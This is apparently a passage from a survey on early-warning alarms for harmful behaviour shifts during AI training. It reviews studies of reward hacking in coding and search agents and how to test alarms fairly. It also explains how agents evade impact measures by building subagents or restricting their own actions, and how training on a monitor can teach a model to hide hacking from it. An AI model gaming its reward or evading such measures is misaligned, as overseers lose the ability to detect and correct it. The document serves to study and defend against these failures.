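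Counting an agent's actions is simpler than comparing probabilities. A count, like a goal-drift score, describes behaviour itself, so it is neither an impact measure nor a policy-change measure.

The 15-step warning of reward collapse from the turn count of Verma's search agent comes from four runs that all tested normalising each part of the reward separately. One crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory around step 213 without learning, and a third had learned nothing by about step 250. It is unclear what reward collapse means in a run that never learned, so the figure is better treated as an observation from one failed project than as a typical lead time.

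Turn counts can also fall. In a run described in *LEGO-RL* (2026), a coding agent stopped acting. Its average number of turns fell from 9.0 to 1.0 between training steps 17 and 25, while its reward dropped to a tenth. Verma's rule, which flags counts at 1.5 times the usual level, would have missed this. A rule that also flagged decreases might have given early warning, because the average had already halved by step 17, from 18.9 over the first five steps. But a count near one, which *LEGO-RL* treats as terminal, shows the failure only after it has happened.

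*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) contains a sharper shift, in a system that searches for information before answering questions. The researchers tested it on the same 1,000 questions every 100 steps:

| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27.0% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Runs with no search | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that gave a final answer | 64.8% | 78.8% | 49.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

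The system stopped searching entirely between steps 300 and 400. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points in that interval, less than the 4.9 points it had lost in the previous one, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed the change. The search count shows it clearly but gave no warning, since it was still normal at step 300. The best candidate for an early sign is the share of runs that reached a final answer, which had dropped from 78.8% to 49.9% by step 300. The tests were so widely spaced that this drop could have come anywhere from just before the shift to nearly 200 steps before it, and with only one training run, it may have been a coincidence.

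#### An alarm tested on new runs

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, ran a more careful test of a rule based on habits. The agents did household tasks in a text game, with up to 50 moves per attempt. They earned a reward for finishing and a small additional reward for predicting what they would observe next.

The training method compared several attempts at the same task and divided the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When every attempt failed, the remaining differences came mainly from the small rewards, and the division could magnify them to full size. Agents therefore learned to seek out situations that were easy to predict. By the end of the collapsed runs, predictions were perfect, but every attempt lasted all 50 moves and failed.

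The alarm goes off when the policy's entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 0.95, and the average attempt lasts at least 95% of the maximum. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then froze them. On three other runs with the same kind of reward, the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse, and it gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. This is much stronger evidence than the turn-count result because Wang froze the rule and counted false alarms, although three collapses are still very few.

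How early the alarm came depends on what counts as the shift. An attempt ends when the agent succeeds, so an average length near the maximum means nearly all attempts are failing. If a successful attempt takes 25 moves, an average of 47.5 allows at most one success in ten. The alarm therefore comes after the agent has become predictable and rarely succeeds, but before it stops succeeding altogether.

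The difference matters because Wang found no way to rescue a collapsed agent. Neither training for 120 more steps nor removing the magnification 70 steps after the collapse worked. Withdrawing the prediction reward early, while the agent was still improving, prevented collapse. In one of the original runs, performance began to fall at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. A warning 13 steps before zero would have come at step 72, well after the decline began and probably too late to save the run.

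The rule also doesn't cover a second kind of collapse. When Wang trained a larger model to predict observations through a separate loss instead of a reward, two of three runs got stuck at zero success. In one, the collapse came at steps 15 to 20 and responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36, but attempts did not lengthen to the full 50 moves, as the alarm requires.

A simpler alarm based only on entropy would have had the opposite problem. In a healthy run of a smaller model, entropy fell to 0.04 before the success rate rose from 28% to 59% between steps 65 and 72. Verma's suggested floor of 0.10 would probably have stopped that run just before it improved.

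### What the model knows about its reward

A model may understand a flaw in its reward before regularly exploiting it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for this in coding models in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. Their term PRIME refers to a combination of three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether a flawed set of tests will accept it, and explaining how the two can differ. PRIME measures the model's knowledge, not its impact or changes in its policy.

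In the main experiment, they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for passing an incomplete set of tests and kept a complete set aside. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones. At successive checkpoints, they showed the model the same hacked solutions, without the test results, and asked one question for each ability. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers earned at least 4.

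| Event | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness passes its threshold | 27 |
| Predicting the flawed tests passes its threshold | 47 |
| Performance on the complete tests peaks | 100 |
| Explaining the flaw passes its threshold | 103 |
| PRIME score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 |

The PRIME score crossed its threshold of 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. But Beigi and colleagues call the threshold descriptive. They read the lead off curves averaged over runs, and did not fix the threshold in advance and test it on new runs. They report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events, which makes the order more convincing than the exact lead.

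Both hacking and PRIME rise during training, so one could appear to predict the other merely because time passes. To check this, Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current hacking rate and PRIME score, and looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| Hacking rate now | 20 steps later, low PRIME | Medium PRIME | High PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
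| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The score adds information in every row. A model that rarely hacks but has a high PRIME score will soon hack more than one that hacks several times as often but has a low score. This is the best evidence here that a signal can help predict future behaviour in ways that current behaviour can't. However, checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 separate runs.

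In the table of events, performance on the complete tests peaked near step 100, before the PRIME score reached 0.35, and later fell from 49% to 12%. A team with trustworthy tests could have watched that figure instead of PRIME, although it would have taken some time to recognise that performance had peaked. PRIME is more useful when no such tests exist, but a team would still need examples of hacked solutions to show the model. The researchers also knew about the flaws throughout, and the probe may not work as well for a flaw that nobody has found.

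The PRIME score is closer to a measure of how readily a model could hack than to a forecast that it will. At about step 180, when 40% of solutions were hacks, Beigi and colleagues changed the reward to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding after the model had almost stopped hacking. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

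The researchers also looked for the three abilities in the network's internal activations and found them slightly earlier, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. They could do this only in retrospect, because they identified the relevant patterns from a checkpoint at step 200. To detect the abilities this early in a live run, a team would need patterns from an earlier run that still fitted the new model.

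*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) covers a much shorter timescale, the time a model takes to write one answer. Signs of reward hacking often appear in the model's activations before they show in the final output, which could let a monitor stop an answer before the model finishes it. The timing differs from model to model, and the tests used a single benchmark. These signs do not indicate when hacking will begin during training.

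### Chauhan's autocorrelation alarm

Chauhan (2025) makes the boldest claim in *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, that an alarm can warn of hacking 700 to 2,800 training steps before it begins, with 100% precision. The alarm relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of fluctuations to last longer near some tipping points. Chauhan tracks the hacking rate separately for five levels of problem difficulty, removes the trend and raises the alarm when the lag-one autocorrelation exceeds 0.7. Because the input is a measure of behaviour, the method needs a reliable way to recognise existing hacking in order to predict more.

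The report compares four ways of rewarding a model. Outcome supervision rewards the final answer, process supervision rewards each reasoning step, and the hybrid combines them. The adaptive version gives more weight to the steps on harder problems. Four methods and five difficulty levels make 20 series, and hacking began in only eight of them within 10,000 steps. The number of onsets the alarm caught follows from the recall that Chauhan reports:

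| Supervision | Onsets | Caught in advance | Average lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3 | 1 | 700 |
| Process | 1 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 3 | 1,833 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 1 | 2,800 |

The perfect precision thus comes from six alarms. If the true precision were 61%, six alarms in a row would still all be correct about one time in twenty. Recall was one third under outcome supervision, where an alarm matters most because hacking started earliest. The alarm succeeded there only at the second-hardest level. It missed hacking on the hardest problems, which began at step 1,100 and reached a rate of 50.6%.

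It's also unclear where these onsets come from. Chauhan labels one result as coming from real training of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which the reward varied 98 times as much under outcome supervision as under process supervision. That run had one random seed and lasted 50 steps, far too few to reach even the earliest onset. The tables of onsets and alarms have no such label. The report also describes a separate experiment with 24 training runs, but each lasted 3,000 steps, so it can't be the source of onsets at steps 5,000 and 8,000.

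The results may come from a simulation, in which case they would depend on whether its designer built in a gradual loss of stability. Until someone repeats the test on documented training runs, the report is a reason to try autocorrelation on hacking rates, but it provides very little evidence that the method works.

### Forecasting the onset before training

*SimHack*, a simulator of reward hacking, makes predictions about a training run without using measurements from that run. Its data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, which cover 33 combinations of model, problem order and settings and include more than 19.3 million attempted solutions. The onset of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. The initial hacking rate does not determine the onset, so the simulator also uses the planned course of training.

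For each problem, the simulator stores the probability that the model will solve it correctly, hack it or do something else. It draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, then raises or lowers the probabilities according to which attempts would have earned more reward. A successful hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others, and the simulator learns the strength of these effects from real reference runs. Repeating the process gives a range of possible onset times for hacking.

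The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight new combinations in a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of the same combination were off by 23.5%. The real runs did worse because the onset varies a lot between repeats, which makes the median of five a noisy estimate, whereas the simulator can produce a hundred runs with little compute.

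The researchers used the forecasts to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings. Hacking tended to begin earlier when training started with easy problems or when the model made more attempts at each problem. But the simulator needs reference runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that can label hacks, so it can't predict the onset of a kind of hacking that nobody has seen.

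*SimHack* provides a standard for judging signals based on impact or policy change, although it measures neither and has no spike to detect. If a forecast made before training puts the onset at step 150, an error of 11.3% is about 17 steps, so an alarm 15 steps ahead adds little for a typical run. An alarm could still be useful for runs that depart from the forecast, and the large differences between repeats suggest there would be many such runs.

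## Testing an alarm, and how alarms fail

Most of the alarms described so far were tested on the same runs used to set their thresholds, and few were tested on many runs in which nothing went wrong. A fair test needs more runs and several decisions made in advance.

### A test procedure

To test an alarm, a team first defines the behaviour shift without using the measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this by planting a flaw in the reward. One language model scored another model's answers, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen quirk, such as self-praise. The researchers logged the score and the bonus separately, and dated the onset of hacking to the first step where the average bonus was large enough and the quirk was common enough among high-scoring answers.

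The measured onset of a behaviour change depends on the thresholds used to define it. In one study, researchers fixed 12 pairs of thresholds beforehand, took the most frequent result as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest results as a range. The range was steps 478 to 492 for self-praise in an instruction-following task, and steps 301 to 443 for a formatting quirk. An alarm at step 290 of the formatting run would therefore have a lead time of between 11 and 153 steps, so lead times should also be reported as ranges.

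The definition should also describe what the agent does, not what it intends. *Misalignment classifiers*, a forum post, points out that a wrong answer may be a deception or a mistake, depending on the agent that gave it. It is also easier to tell when an agent first edited the scoring script than when it first tried to cheat.

Next the team fixes the threshold, the reference window and the range of lead times that will count as a warning. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days before the tipping point, but with a false positive rate over 50%. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the false positive rate was about 10% and the alarm detected up to 65% of real cases. Choosing between these thresholds after seeing the results can make the alarm look better than it is.

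The test runs must include some in which the behaviour doesn't change. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that rising variability preceded every known financial crash it examined, but seven other strong rises were not followed by one. Wang and colleagues trained models in eight settings, two of which never produced hacking, but their main comparison of detectors covers only the six that did, so it can't show how often the detectors would raise an alarm in a healthy run. Even if an alarm stays silent in 11 healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly one in four. It takes about 60 silent healthy runs to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 20.

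Runs that never reach the hacking threshold also need accurate labels. *SimHack* sets their onset to the last training step. That convention is workable for forecasting a median, but in a test of an alarm it would count a false alarm near the end of a healthy run as a successful warning.

A team has to test its alarm on whole runs that it did not use to set the threshold. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, so a team that sets the threshold on half of a run's checkpoints and tests it on the other half is testing on near copies. An alarm meant for new tasks or settings also has to be tested on settings that played no part in its design. *SimHack*'s main test did this, with ten training runs for each new combination of settings.

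The team then compares the alarm with simple baselines, such as reward, entropy and the number of elapsed steps. To keep the comparison fair, the team sets every baseline's threshold on the same runs and allows each baseline the same number of false alarms. If the shifts in one setup always come between steps 580 and 640, a rule that raises an alarm at step 540 of every run will catch all of them 40 to 100 steps ahead without measuring anything. The problem shows up only in runs without a shift, because the rule raises an alarm in those too. Such a rule would do badly on Wang and colleagues' six runs, where onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

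A report on an alarm test should include precision (the share of alarms followed by a shift within the window), recall (the share of shifts that had a warning), the number of false alarms per run, and the spread of lead times. An average lead time can be misleading. Lead times of 5, 10 and 300 steps average 105, but a team that needs 20 steps to react would have been too late in two of the three cases.

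Misses can also distort an average. Wang and colleagues scored detectors by the distance between the onset and the date each detector gave. One simple monitor missed the onset in three of six runs, and its errors in the other three added up to 217 steps. A coding agent found all six onsets but had a higher total, 269 steps. The researchers therefore list misses separately. Their score also treats ten steps early and ten steps late as equal, which suits locating an onset but not testing early warning.

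Natural shifts in behaviour may be too rare to use for measuring an alarm's recall, the share of real shifts it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals*, another forum post, suggests planting known faults in models and counting how many a test catches. If a test flags 3 cases in 100 with no false alarms, there are probably about five faults if it catches 60% of them, and about three if it catches 99%. Planted faults may be cruder than natural ones and easier to catch, so recall measured this way is probably too high.

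### Base rates

Even an alarm that does well in testing can be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose a team's logs contain 1,000 windows, and 10 of them come just before a shift. The alarm goes off in 80% of those 10 and in 5% of the other 990. That makes 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, for a precision of about 14%. In general, if *b* is the share of windows that precede a shift, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false alarm rate,

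$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The same alarm gives very different results as shifts become rarer:

| Windows before a shift, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

Researchers often test on equal numbers of good and bad cases, as in the first row. An alarm with 94% precision in such a test can have 14% precision in ordinary training. To reach 50% precision when 10 windows in 1,000 precede a shift, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.8% without losing recall.

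An alarm with a precision of 14% may still be useful, because it raises the estimated chance of a shift from 1% to 14%. That justifies saving a checkpoint and running more tests, though probably not halting an expensive run. If a second test has the same recall and false alarm rate, and its errors are unrelated to the first alarm's, applying it to the 58 alarms leaves about 6.4 true and 2.5 false ones, a precision of 72%. Two thresholds on the same measure would not achieve this, because their errors would mostly overlap.

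Counting windows rather than shifts can also overstate the amount of evidence. The team with the box-carrying robot accepts lead times of 20 to 100 steps and tests a checkpoint every ten steps, so each shift has nine checkpoints in that range, each with its own window. Ten such windows therefore come from about one shift, and a recall of 80% across them is little evidence of how well the alarm will detect the next shift.

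Actual error rates can be much worse than in this example. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated error rates for the rising variance that ecologists use as a warning. They fitted two models to each of three datasets, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards a fold, a tipping point where a stable state disappears. They generated 500 series from each fitted model and checked how well the trend in variance separated the two groups. They also tried a likelihood method, which compares how well the two models fit a series.

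| Data | Readings | Crashes caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Likelihood | False alarms when catching 90%: variance | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that goes off in 5% of stable series and 5% of those heading for collapse carries no information, and its precision equals the base rate of collapse. Boettiger and Hastings call their test a best case because every generated series satisfied the assumptions behind the warning sign. The likelihood method had a further advantage because it used the same models that had generated the series.

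### Studying only the runs that failed

Many tests of early warnings start from a known collapse and look backwards. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why this is misleading. The title refers to a Californian trial in which the prosecution calculated that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the victim's description. The lower courts convicted, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. The prosecution's figure is not the chance that a matching person is innocent, and in a city of millions several people might match.

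Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so nothing was pushing the populations towards a tipping point, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. Just before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the full set of simulations, although the same random process had produced them all.

A population far below its usual size tends strongly to recover, so it can reach the threshold only through a quick run of losses. Such a run makes successive readings more alike and more widely spread, which raises both autocorrelation and variance in the last windows. Choosing populations because they collapsed therefore selects for these runs.

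The ecologist John Drake took this result to mean that the pattern might forecast collapses caused by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the pattern appears in any large deviation, even in a system with a single stable state, which has no other state to tip into. They added that large deviations are rare but fast. The wait for a deviation of size *L* grows as exp(*L*²/σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise, but its duration grows only as log(*L*/σ). Increasing *L* from 2σ to 4σ multiplies the wait by about 160,000 but only doubles the duration, so even a genuine sign would leave little time to act.

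Looking only at failed training runs can lead to the same error. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail, and impact spiked beforehand in 9 of the 10. A report on the failures alone would give a recall of 90%. But if impact also spiked in 45 of the 90 healthy runs, only 9 of the 54 runs with spikes failed, or 17%, compared with 10% of all runs.

The more logs an engineer searches after a failure, the more likely they are to find a signal that spiked beforehand by chance and mistake it for a warning. If a team records 20 unrelated signals, and each has a 10% chance of spiking in any given stretch of 100 steps, at least one will spike in the 100 steps before a failure 88% of the time.

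Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the problem, because researchers keep every replicate whatever its outcome. Training runs are much easier to repeat than a lake's collapse. A team that finds a promising spike in a failed run can fix the alarm rule, train the same setup again with, say, 30 new seeds, and count the outcomes of all 30 runs.

### Agents that act through other agents

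An agent's own actions can also make a measure fail. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks only the agent's own ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. In the forum post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes how an agent can exploit this by building a second agent, called a subagent, to act for it.

In the post's gridworld, a robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, so the robot's ability to pursue it depends on its distance from that button. Parts for a second robot lie nearby. Assembling them doesn't change the distance, so the reading is zero. The first robot programs the second to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. Because of the delay, the second robot can't get in the way, so the reading is still zero when the first robot switches it on. From then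 on the first robot does nothing, so with the stepwise baseline the reading stays at zero however much the second robot changes the gridworld.

Inaction rollouts close part of this gap. The first robot stands still both in the rollouts and in reality, so the simulated futures include whatever the second robot will actually do. The second robot must then leave the first one's abilities unchanged, which limits pressing the red button but not gaining the ability to press it. Suppose the first robot starts eight squares from the button, and each step multiplies the value of reaching it by 0.9. Its ability is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If it walked past the button at a distance of one square, its ability would rise to 0.9, and a measure with the inaction baseline would read 0.47. When a second robot that takes no orders walks the same path, the first robot's ability stays at 0.43 and the measure reads zero.

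An agent can also exploit the loophole without a second robot, by restricting its own future actions. A robot that jams its steering before it sets off can move straight past the red button without any rise in its measured ability, because it can no longer turn towards the button. Measures that penalise only lost abilities, such as relative reachability, are more robust when they use the inaction baseline, since a subagent doesn't help an agent that must stay as capable as before.

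Commenters on the post disagree about how serious this is. One compares it to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and expects that a robust measure will need details of each environment. A defender of AUP answers that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. The SafeLife results support the defender on ordinary side effects, but the agents in those experiments were far too simple to design a subagent.

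A proposed repair replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. A subagent could then keep the measured impact low only by limiting the agent's ability to do that task, so the agent would seem to have no reason to build one. In the off-switch gridworld, agents with the original measure disabled the switch at penalty weights up to 1, while agents with the repaired measure and a new scale did so only at weights up to 0.125.

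The agent can still get around the repaired measure by programming the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and not at all if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then both delay the agent by one turn, so the expected reward is the same and the reading is zero throughout. Critics add that this version can't prevent side effects even in principle, because a vase that is irrelevant to the task doesn't affect the measure.

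An agent may delegate for ordinary reasons even if it isn't trained on the impact measure's reading. A language model agent can start other agents or leave a script running, and a measure of its own abilities would miss what they do. A count of changes in the world includes changes made by those agents and scripts, provided that the baseline is a world in which the first agent never acted. With a stepwise baseline, the count would be zero once the first agent stopped acting, even if what it started was still making changes.

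### Training against the measure

Adding a measure to the reward creates a more general risk that the policy will learn to evade it. According to *SimHack*, putting a hacking monitor's verdict into the reward may teach a model to hide its hacking from the monitor. Each update moves the policy towards lower readings, and a policy that hides the behaviour can score as well as one that has stopped it. If engineers only observe the measure and keep it out of the reward, the updates don't depend on it.

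The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with an invented example. In it, only 10% of a lab's training ideas produce an aligned AI, one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 AIs, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A lab that discards every AI that fails and tries another idea at random would need between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes, and that AI would have the same 50% chance of being aligned.

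Now suppose the lab penalises failing the test during training, and a tiny change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned AI pass. Almost every AI will then pass, and the chance that a passing AI is aligned will probably be close to the original 10%. According to the post, holding the test back helps less if aligned AIs are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of AIs are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%.

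A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also improve the AI. The odds that an AI which passes is aligned are the product of two numbers:

$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before the test}$$

Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio but may raise the prior odds that the AI is aligned. In the original example, their product is 9 × 1/9, or even odds. If training made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned AIs to 60%, the odds after a pass would improve to 1 × 1.5. The AI would probably be safer, but the test would be useless as an alarm because the 40% of AIs that were misaligned would be just as likely to pass.

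A team that wants both benefits can train on one measure and keep another for observation. According to the reply, however, training on a very similar measure also weakens the one held back. Most developers already penalise KL divergence from a reference policy when they tune chat models, so a KL alarm in such a run monitors a quantity that training is pushing down. The penalty also puts some of the same pressure on related policy distances.

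Observing an alarm without training on it still creates some selection pressure. Engineers who keep adjusting their settings until the alarm stays silent are selecting runs that don't trigger it, and some of those runs will be bad ones that the alarm can't detect. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training, because it acts through a few human decisions instead of thousands of updates. Retesting the alarm on newly planted faults would show whether its recall has fallen.

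### Small harms and large harmless changes

An alarm can fail even when it has been tested carefully and the agent is not trying to evade it. The chemical plant example showed that a low reading can hide a serious harm. Improvements can also produce large readings. Lindner and colleagues imagine the plant's system finding a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which an impact measure would count against it.

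Suppose the box-carrying robot moves 40 objects to clear a room for painters, and on another day unplugs a freezer, moving only the plug. A count of displaced objects gives the harmless job a score of 40 and the harmful act a score of 1. Any threshold low enough to flag the unplugging would also flag the room clearing. A more accurate count wouldn't help, because both counts are already correct.

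A test set containing only broken vases would miss this weakness, so the planted cases should include harmful changes that barely affect the measure and harmless changes that affect it a lot. Results for each kind should be reported separately. For a policy distance, the first kind could be modelled on the insulin controller whose doses were only slightly too low, and the second on the Atari agent whose preferred actions kept switching after its score had levelled off.
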